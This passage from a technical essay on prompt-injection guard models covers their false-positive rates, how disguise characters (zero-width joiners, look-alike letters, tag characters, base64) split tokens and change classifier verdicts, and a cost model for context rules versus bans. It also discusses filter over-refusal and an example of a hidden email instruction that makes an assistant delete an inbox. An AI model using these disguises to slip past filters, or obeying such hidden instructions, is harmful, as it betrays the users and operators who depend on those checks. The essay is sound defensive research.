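| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

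Trigger words explain only part of these errors, since the first three models also flagged 65 to 73 percent of the ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject but missed most of the attacks.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the trigger words from prompts that contained three of them. The false positive rate fell from 53.9 to 23.8 percent for ProtectAI v2 and from 11.5 to 1.7 percent for Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2. It barely changed for Deepset's classifier, from 87.6 to 86.7 percent, so the trigger words were not the cause of most of its false positives.

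InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own model. After they added 435 artificial attacks in 17 formats, including base64, HTML and Markdown, to its training data, the model caught more attacks, but its NotInject score fell from 75.2 to 64.3 percent. To correct this, they gave the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts with the flagged tokens and retrained the model, which raised the score to 87.3 percent. A developer could use the same check to see whether a classifier flags a joiner or a tag character by itself.

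### Tests on real prompts and tool output

Newer safety models make fewer errors on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7 percent of the prompts with three trigger words and Granite flagged 10.6 percent. But a model can do well on NotInject and still block many other harmless texts.

For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public datasets. Their best detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, but blocked 31 percent of these prompts. Changing the threshold helped little because the detector's confidence scores were usually high, even when it was wrong. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false positive rate was 22.6 percent.

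Shire and Kim also wrote 600 harmless prompts. Training on similar prompts nearly eliminated the errors on those 600 but left many of the errors on the public prompts. A developer who writes both the extra training examples and the test could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

Liu tested 15 guard models on what an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and customer records. Liu collected these texts by replaying the correct tool calls in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without an attacker, so every output was harmless. False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90 percent. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 59.8 percent of the tasks. It classified a message saying only "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input Liu tried.

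Errors on prose did not predict errors on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2 percent of business emails but 66.9 percent of the outputs from τ-bench, which are in the data format JSON. Markup and labels had a large effect:

| Guard model | Text | Change | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | README files | Remove markup | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | README files | Remove markup | 9.8% | 4.2% |
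| PIGuard | AgentDojo outputs | Remove field names | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Sheltron | τ-bench outputs | Label the text as a tool result | 85.6% | 4.4% |

After Liu removed the field names, PIGuard caught about as many attacks as before at its usual threshold. But when Liu raised the threshold to allow only 1 percent false positives, PIGuard caught 3 percent of the attacks.

Over-defence is avoidable. Horizon-Labs, a guard model trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7 percent of those from τ-bench. With the threshold set for 1 percent false positives, it caught 82 and 100 percent of the attacks in those benchmarks. It caught only 38 percent in a third benchmark made of emails, tables and code, so operators need to test a guard model on the kind of text it will screen. Running several detectors together to catch more attacks can also raise false positives.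 In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a combination's false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts.

### Refusals in live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a new version with the original. *PGuard* (2026) reports on a general safety filter for text and images.

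| Filter | Traffic | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original Constitutional Classifiers | Production traffic, honest and hostile | 0.38% |
| New version, from Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries in December 2025, honest and hostile | 0.05% |
| *PGuard*, text | Real harmless queries | 3.7% to 5.1% |
| *PGuard*, text with images | Real harmless queries | 0.1% to 0.6% |

If nearly all the Claude queries were honest, the new version's false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05 percent. None of these filters was built mainly to find prompt injection, so the rates are only a rough guide to what an injection filter might achieve.

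A classifier's error rate on particular subjects can also be much higher than its average. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original version flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26 percent of those in a harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

Anthropic deliberately gave its Fable 5 model a wider "safety margin", a zone of mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A less capable model handles the blocked requests. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Anthropic's system card. Anthropic expected many false positives for biologists and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut false positives in biology by 85 percent, according to a summary on the website 0dev.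 Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

### Differences between languages

Most published error rates by language are for chat models that refuse requests themselves, not for guard models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often three models refused harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Llama refused 25 percent in Amharic and 11 percent in Czech, while Olmo refused 6.5 percent in Amharic and 48 percent in Czech. Language alone can't explain these opposite results, and training probably matters more. After additional safety training in many languages, Llama refused none of the prompts in either language.

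In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 2 percent of medical questions in Zulu, 1.5 percent in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06 percent across nine languages. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused about half of the harmless prompts. The clearer difference between languages was that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in African languages than in English.

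### How an unusual character changes the verdict

An invisible character can split a word such as "funding" into a combination of tokens that is rare in the classifier's training data or appears there only in attacks. The classifier's output can therefore change even though the text looks the same to a person.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured this effect on nine detectors of AI-written text. Each was set to flag about 1 percent of human-written documents before zero-width characters were inserted. After the insertions, a detector that measures how predictable a text is flagged 98 percent of the human documents. Two trained classifiers, which are more like guard models, flagged none of the human documents, but they also no longer flagged any AI-written text. The insertions were much denser than the joiners in a Persian email, so ordinary Persian should have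 a smaller effect.

A disguise that defeats a small classifier may not stop the main model from understanding the text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that many large models could still solve mathematical problems containing several times as many invisible characters as visible ones.

Cleaning the text first can restore the tokens that the classifier knows. When Shill and Nandi removed the zero-width characters, the predictability detector's false positive rate returned to 1 percent. Look-alike letters were harder to repair. The Unicode Consortium's full table replaced 98 percent of the substituted letters, compared with 62 percent for the researchers' own table of 47 pairs. But the full table altered 15 percent of the unmodified documents, compared with 3 percent for the smaller one. It also increased false positives for four of the nine detectors,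 partly because it turns a capital I into a lowercase l.

All these documents were in English. Even the small table replaces 26 Cyrillic characters with Latin letters, so a filter for Russian email would have to apply the table only to words that mix the two alphabets.

The filter can also score the unusual characters it recorded before cleaning. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a filter for job applications that reports joiners, bidi controls and words in mixed scripts as separate findings. The most serious finding counts most and each further one adds less, so weak signals alone can't produce the highest risk score, however many there are. Its developers chose this method because a false positive harms a real applicant. The filter would still report the joiners in a correctly spelled Persian CV as a finding unless it first applied a context rule to them.

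A character rule could trigger a stricter check like the one in Anthropic's newer system. In that system, a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal values and uses very little compute, sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, so about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe escalates still go through.

### A test with matched pairs

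Very little published evidence shows how guard models treat honest text containing dual-use tokens. PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters, but no harmless texts with the same disguises, and it covers only English. NotInject has 84 multilingual prompts, but Li and Liu don't give separate scores for them. *SelfGuard* (2026) comes closer, testing a detector that checks text and images together on 218 harmless inputs in unusual formats. The detector flagged 18 percent of harmless inputs with alarming words and made fewer errors on the unusually formatted ones.

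Li and colleagues suggest a way to isolate the effect of a single word. They compare a harmless prompt with two copies, one containing a trigger word and the other a neutral technical term of similar length. A test for dual-use tokens could use the same idea and add a hostile text:

| Token | Honest text | Control without the token | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian email containing "a letter" | Similar email whose words don't need the character | Instruction with the character inside its words |
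| Mixed scripts | Laboratory note about TNFα | The same note with "TNF-alpha" | Instruction with some Cyrillic letters |
| Tag characters | Match report with the Welsh flag | The same report with the French flag | Instruction written in tag characters |
| Base64 | Bug report with a certificate | The same report with the certificate described in words | The same report with an encoded instruction |
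| Angle brackets | Question about `vector<int>` | Question about `int` | Instruction hidden in an HTML tag |

The honest texts and their controls show how many false positives the token causes:

effect = (b − c) / n

In this calculation, n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which the filter blocks only the text with the token, and c is the number in which it blocks only the control. If b is 60 and c is 10 among 1,000 pairs, the token raises the false positive rate by (60 − 10) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points. The hostile texts show whether the filter avoids false positives only by letting everything through.

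Testing a filter for false alarms requires many honest texts. If a filter makes no errors on n honest texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For a group of 113 texts, as in NotInject, that limit is 2.7 percent. Showing that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one honest text in 10,000 would take about 30,000 texts without an error. Even that rate would produce hundreds of false alarms for every hidden attack on GitHub.

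The honest texts should come from real emails, bug reports and documents, since Shire and Kim's results on prompts they had written didn't carry over to public ones. The test should report results separately for each language and token, because a large number of English texts could hide a failure on Persian. It should also compare the text that reaches the model with the original, because a filter could let every Persian email through and still introduce misspellings.

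## When a context rule beats a blanket ban

A matched-pair test can measure how often a filter blocks honest text, but that rate alone isn't enough to choose a rule. A context rule that wrongly refuses 1 percent of Persian emails is far better than a ban that refuses most of them, but in a field where nobody writes Persian, the same ban may harm no one. An operator can compare the two rules by estimating the harm each would cause for one token in one field.

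### The cost of each rule

The comparison needs seven quantities:

- b is the share of honest messages that use the token.
- f is the share of those messages that the context rule wrongly refuses.
- p is the share of all messages that attack with the token.
- m is the share of those attacks that the context rule misses.
- F is the cost of a false positive.
- M is the cost of a missed attack.
- k is the cost of running the context rule, per message.

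A blanket ban refuses every honest message that uses the token. Since 1 − p of all messages are honest, the ban's average cost per message is

(1 − p)bF

This assumes that the ban catches every attack with the token and costs almost nothing to run. The context rule refuses fewer honest messages, but it misses some attacks and takes more computing:

(1 − p)bfF + pmM + k

The context rule is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)b(1 − f)F is greater than pmM + k. If attacks are rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference, which leaves

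b(1 − f)F > pmM + k

A context rule beats a blanket ban when the harm to honest writers that it avoids outweighs the extra harm from missed attacks and the extra work of running the rule.

### Two cases with illustrative figures

Suppose a company has a support inbox for Persian-speaking customers and an English-only username field on its website. The token is the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ). All figures here are invented. In both places, f = 0.01, p = 0.00001, m = 0.05, F = 1, M = 1,000 and k = 0.

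The two cases differ only in b. If 60 percent of honest messages in the inbox contain a ZWNJ, the left side is 0.6 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.594 and the right side is 0.00001 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.0005, so the context rule is better. If only one honest username in 100,000 contains a ZWNJ, the left side falls to about 0.00001 while the right side stays the same, so the ban is better. With these figures, the context rule is better when more than about one honest message in 2,000 contains the character, and the ban is better below that.

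*Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (Baktash, Dawodi and Ahmadi, 2026) provides a real figure for b. Of its 737 written survey answers in Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan, 38 percent contained a ZWNJ. Half of the answers had no more than 96 characters, so a longer support email would be more likely to contain one. Even with b at 0.38, the left side would be about 750 times the right.

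The operator could also have no rule for the token, at an average cost of pM. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Cost per message, Persian inbox | Cost per username, English-only field |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Context rule | 0.0065 | 0.0005 |
| Blanket ban | 0.6 | 0.00001 |

In the inbox, the context rule is only slightly better than no rule. If it wrongly refused 2 percent of the honest messages with a ZWNJ instead of 1 percent, the loss would be 0.0125 per message, and the company would do better to let everything through. A context rule easily beats a ban when honest use is common, so an operator should also compare it with having no rule.

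### What favours each choice

A context rule is more favourable when honest use is frequent, because frequent honest use raises b. The operator has to measure b separately for each field. For example, angle brackets are common in programming questions, but GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) says there is no reason to accept them in a username.

A published grammar describes precisely where honest text uses the token, and it lowers both f and m. The joiner conditions and the emoji lists are examples. A longer list of suspicious characters can lower m but raise f, as the full Unicode look-alike table did in Shill and Nandi's tests.

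The grammar for tag characters can be as short as three fixed flag sequences. Microsoft exempted the flags, yet AWS accepted their loss, and the size of F may explain the difference. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains one of the flags, and a rule that allows them rejects no honest messages and misses one attack in 1,000. With p and M as before, the right side is 0.00001. If a ban rejects the whole message, F is 1 and the left side is 0.001, which is 100 times as large. If the ban only turns the flag black, and that does a hundredth as much harm as losing the message, the two sides are equal. AWS's shorter code would then be a reasonable tiebreaker.

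A typed field has a declared kind of content, such as a date or an image. The type can show where a token belongs, as when an email labels an attachment as base64. It can also make a ban harmless, as when a date field rejects the ZWNJ, which no legitimate date contains. Free text has neither advantage. OWASP, as quoted in ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free form Unicode text in Python*, says free-text fields are the most difficult to validate. Honest writers also need unusual characters most in these fields, so the most important context rules are the hardest to write.

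The filter must also interpret text the same way the model's software does, or m will be higher than the value measured in tests. AWS found that models and programming environments can interpret the same sequence of characters very differently. For example, many models can reassemble a tag character from two adjacent surrogates, so a rule that ignored surrogates would miss text that the model can read. If the operator can't make the two interpretations match, a ban is safer, at least for the sequences where they differ.

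A context rule is also more attractive when a miss does little harm, because M is then lower. A ban is better when honest use is rare, a miss does serious harm, and no reliable rule separates honest use from attacks. A ban is also more attractive when F is small because the sender sees an error and can easily try again.

### Defaults for five kinds of field

Saint-Andre and Blanchet divide text fields into two classes. For identifiers such as usernames and file names, they put safety ahead of expressiveness and exclude spaces and most symbols. For free-form strings such as nicknames and passwords, they put expressiveness first. Both classes accept joiners only under a context rule. Even the free-form class excludes line breaks and tag characters, so it would be too strict for an email.

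The defaults below apply the same idea to text that an AI system handles. "Tool arguments" are the values a model supplies when it runs another program, such as the date and room for a booking. "Check" means the filter sends the text to a stricter check.

| Token | Usernames | Chat | Retrieved pages | Code | Tool arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | One script; compare skeletons with existing names | Keep; match phrases on a skeleton copy | As in chat, with strict rules for links | Keep; warn about confusable names | Exact values from a list where possible |
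| Bidi controls | Ban | Keep if closed; check overrides | As in chat | Keep if closed in the same string or comment | Ban, except in message text |
| Joiners | Ban, or joiner conditions if users' languages need them | Joiner conditions and emoji | As in chat | Joiner conditions and emoji | Ban in codes and numbers; conditions in names and text |
| Tag characters | Ban | Keep in listed flags; check the rest | As in chat | As in chat | Ban, except for flags in message text |
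| Base64 and other encodings | No rule | Decode and inspect a copy | Accept by declared type; decode other strings | Keep; inspect a copy | Accept only in fields meant for it |
| HTML comments | Ban | Keep as visible text | Remove | Keep | Ban, except in HTML or code fields |
| Angle brackets | Ban | Keep | Parse as HTML; keep in code samples | Keep | Ban, except in text or code fields |
| Written role markers | Ban | Encode as ordinary characters | As in chat | As in chat | As in chat |

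Usernames have the most bans because b is usually low and the person can choose another name. The site should explain each refusal, since honest users may not know what they typed. For example, Saint-Andre and Blanchet report that some devices produce a zero-width joiner when the user presses the space bar. The username column has no rule for base64 because many ordinary names are also valid base64.

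Tool arguments also need strict rules. M is high because the next program acts on these values, and F is low because the model can read an error message and try again. But a message the assistant sends for a Persian speaker still needs its joiners.

In code, an unwanted change can break a program, so most of the defaults keep the token. The operator has to limit the harm from hostile HTML comments in some other way.

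Whether to allow joiners in variable names is a closer decision. On a C++ mailing list, one participant was surprised that Unicode's rules for names allow the zero-width joiner unless a programming language opts out. Leroy (2024), in *UAX Profiles*, replied that modern languages such as Persian need both joiners for correct spelling. In an earlier message that day, Leroy (2024) recommended handling invisible characters with compiler warnings, marks in the editor and linters, which are programs that look for likely mistakes. A false warning does much less harm than a false refusal, because the programmer can look at the name and carry on.

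### When attackers adapt to the exceptions

Attackers can study the exceptions and fit their text to them, which raises m. In the Persian inbox, the context rule would be better than a ban even if it missed every attack, because the right side would be only 0.01. That rule would still be worse than no rule, since it would refuse some honest messages. If attacks also became a hundred times as common, the right side would rise to 1 and the ban would be better. An operator therefore has to keep measuring p and m after choosing a rule.

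Attackers adapt to bans too. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another method, such as a different character or plain words. Under the ban, a share s of all attacks succeeds. Under the context rule, the share is m + (1 − m)s, because some attacks get through directly and some of the blocked attackers switch. The difference is m(1 − s), so the comparison becomes

b(1 − f)F > pm(1 − s)M + k

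If s, the share of blocked attackers who would succeed another way, is 80 percent, the extra harm from the context rule's misses falls from 0.0005 to 0.0001 per message. The ban would still be better for the username field unless s exceeded 98 percent. The loan spammers that Microsoft observed kept spamming after they gave up tag characters, which suggests that s can be high for email.

Those spammers were slower to change how they sent their mail. Microsoft found that about 98.5 percent of the messages matched one pattern of sender addresses, used by a legitimate marketing service. Blocking the service would have hurt its honest customers, so Microsoft recommends checking for the characters together with the finance-themed names and using the sending pattern as supporting evidence. Exceptions, including firewall exclusions, are similarly safer when they depend on something the sender can't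 easily change.

An operator can also withdraw an exception that attackers exploit. For domain names, however, Sullivan, Thaler and colleagues (2013) warn in *Principles for Unicode Code Point Inclusion in Labels in the DNS* that it is very hard to prohibit a character once an operator has permitted it. They recommend rejecting a character when in doubt. The same caution makes sense for usernames, because people come to depend on the names they have registered. It matters less for incoming email, where a stricter rule doesn't affect messages that have already arrived.

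### When complex rules have bugs

In *CONTEXTJ in TLD DNS-Labels (draft-liman-tld-names-05)*, Klensin (2011) doubted that the joiner rules in the 2008 standard for international domain names were safe for top-level domains (endings such as .com), which serve the whole world. Klensin had fought to include those rules in the standard, but argued that software at the top level needs simple rules because "complex procedures based on layers of tables are rarely implemented correctly".

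Klensin also pointed out that software can't reliably guess the language of a string of a few characters, although it does better with longer text. That problem is smaller for an email than for a domain name. The joiner conditions avoid it because they don't depend on the language.

Simple bans have bugs as well. The Java function in which AWS found the surrogate problem also has a boundary error. It fails to remove the first and last code points of the range, U+E0000 and U+E007F, and an attacker could still use either one to split a word.

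Baktash and colleagues describe a bug in their own data caused by confusable Arabic and Persian versions of the letters kaf and ya. Their software failed to match the labels survey respondents had chosen, so six columns of results contained only zeros, including one that should have recorded 442 people affected by school closures. A filter with a list of Persian attack phrases could fail in the same way and go unnoticed for a long time, so an operator should investigate any rule that never matches anything.

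f and m should come from tests of the running software, so that they reflect its bugs. Operators can also reuse established parsers, as in the later version of the angle-bracket fix for GitHub's server, and keep the number of different rules small. Saint-Andre and Blanchet would ideally have only two or three sets of rules for all the names, addresses and passwords in internet protocols. If a context rule is still too buggy to trust, the operator can have it flag messages until it improves, which does less damage than refusing them.

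### Who pays for a ban

The comparison adds up harm over all messages, so a large harm to a small group can barely affect the result. Better measurements won't fix this.

Suppose another company receives one Persian message in every 2,000, and 60 percent of those contain a ZWNJ. Then b is 0.0003, the left side is about 0.0003, and the right side is still 0.0005. The formula favours a ban, but that ban would refuse 60 percent of the Persian messages and hardly any others. A Persian speaker who wrote ten emails would almost certainly have at least one refused. With these figures, the formula favours a ban whenever fewer than about one message in 1,200 is in Persian.

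The company can avoid this result by comparing the context rule and the ban separately for each language. The context rule still wins for Persian messages, where b is 0.6, but a ban wins for English messages, where b is close to zero. The joiner conditions produce both results with one rule, because they reject a ZWNJ inside an English word. An attacker writing in English could hardly use the exception, so m would probably be well below the 0.05 in the example, and the context rule might win even on the combined figures.

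The operator could also set a limit that applies regardless of the average, such as refusing no more than 1 percent of honest messages in any language the filter serves. Checking this limit requires test data in each language, which may be scarce. Baktash and colleagues report that more than 30 million people speak Dari, but no tokenizer or language model exists specifically for it.

People who set rules for domain names have argued about this for years. In the discussion with Klensin, Behnam Esfahbod objected that the ZWNJ is not a quirk of Persian or an optional matter of style. Klensin agreed that it was important, but replied that a string had never been entitled to become a domain name just because it was a valid word in some language. Two years later, Sullivan, Klensin and others acknowledged that any set of rules puts communities at a disadvantage if the rule makers don't hear from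 them or understand their writing systems. They considered this effectively impossible to prevent.

ICANN (2017), which coordinates the internet's top-level domains, chose a blanket ban for those in Arabic script. It excluded all combining marks, such as separate vowel signs, although some languages require them. One reason was that allowing the marks safely would need additional rules and complicate the design. Bortzmeyer (2013), in *RFC 6912*, criticized Sullivan and colleagues for offering little argument for their principles, and noted that they don't explain why they rule out allowing every character.

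Strict rules are easier to justify for domain names than for prompts, because two emails can look alike without harming anyone. Sullivan and colleagues also accept more complicated rules where the users are a single, clearly defined language community, and a Persian support inbox fits that description.

Saint-Andre and Blanchet admit that supporting only ASCII is often the safest option, and call this unfortunate. It may also be the cheapest for an operator, since customers who can't write in their own language may leave without complaining.

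### Limiting the harm from a miss

M is an average over all attacks that get past the filter, including those the model doesn't follow. If a successful attack costs 20,000 and the model follows one in twenty of the instructions the filter misses, M is 1,000. Better training can lower M by making the model less likely to obey, and the operator can lower it by limiting the damage when the model does.

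In an example from AWS, a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and a hidden instruction makes it delete the whole inbox. The assistant can do this only because it has permission to delete messages, which a summary doesn't require. Microsoft likewise says the harm from hidden text depends on the assistant's permissions and safeguards.

An operator can reduce those permissions after the assistant has read untrusted text. For example, once the conversation contains an email from a stranger, the software around the model could block it from deleting messages, sending files or making payments without a person's approval. The model might still try to follow the hidden instruction, but the attempt would fail.

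Suppose these limits reduce M from 1,000 to 10 and the other figures stay the same:

| Policy | Cost per message, Persian inbox | Cost per username, English-only field |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Context rule | 0.006 | 0.000005 |
| Blanket ban | 0.6 | 0.00001 |

In the username field, the context rule is now the cheapest policy, although even a small running cost would make the ban cheaper. In the inbox, having no rule is now cheapest, because the context rule's false positives cost more than the attacks it stops. The company could keep the rule there and have it flag unusual joiners without refusing the messages.

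Limiting the assistant's permissions is even more valuable when a miss could be extremely damaging. If M were above about 1.2 million, the formula would favour a ban in the Persian inbox too. The company would then lose 60 percent of its honest Persian mail, and an attacker could still send the same instruction without a ZWNJ. Limited permissions would protect against both versions of the attack without restricting how customers spell.

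The formula doesn't account for how approval steps interrupt honest users, who may start approving requests without reading them if prompted too often. An operator could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and let the assistant move a message to a recoverable trash folder without approval.
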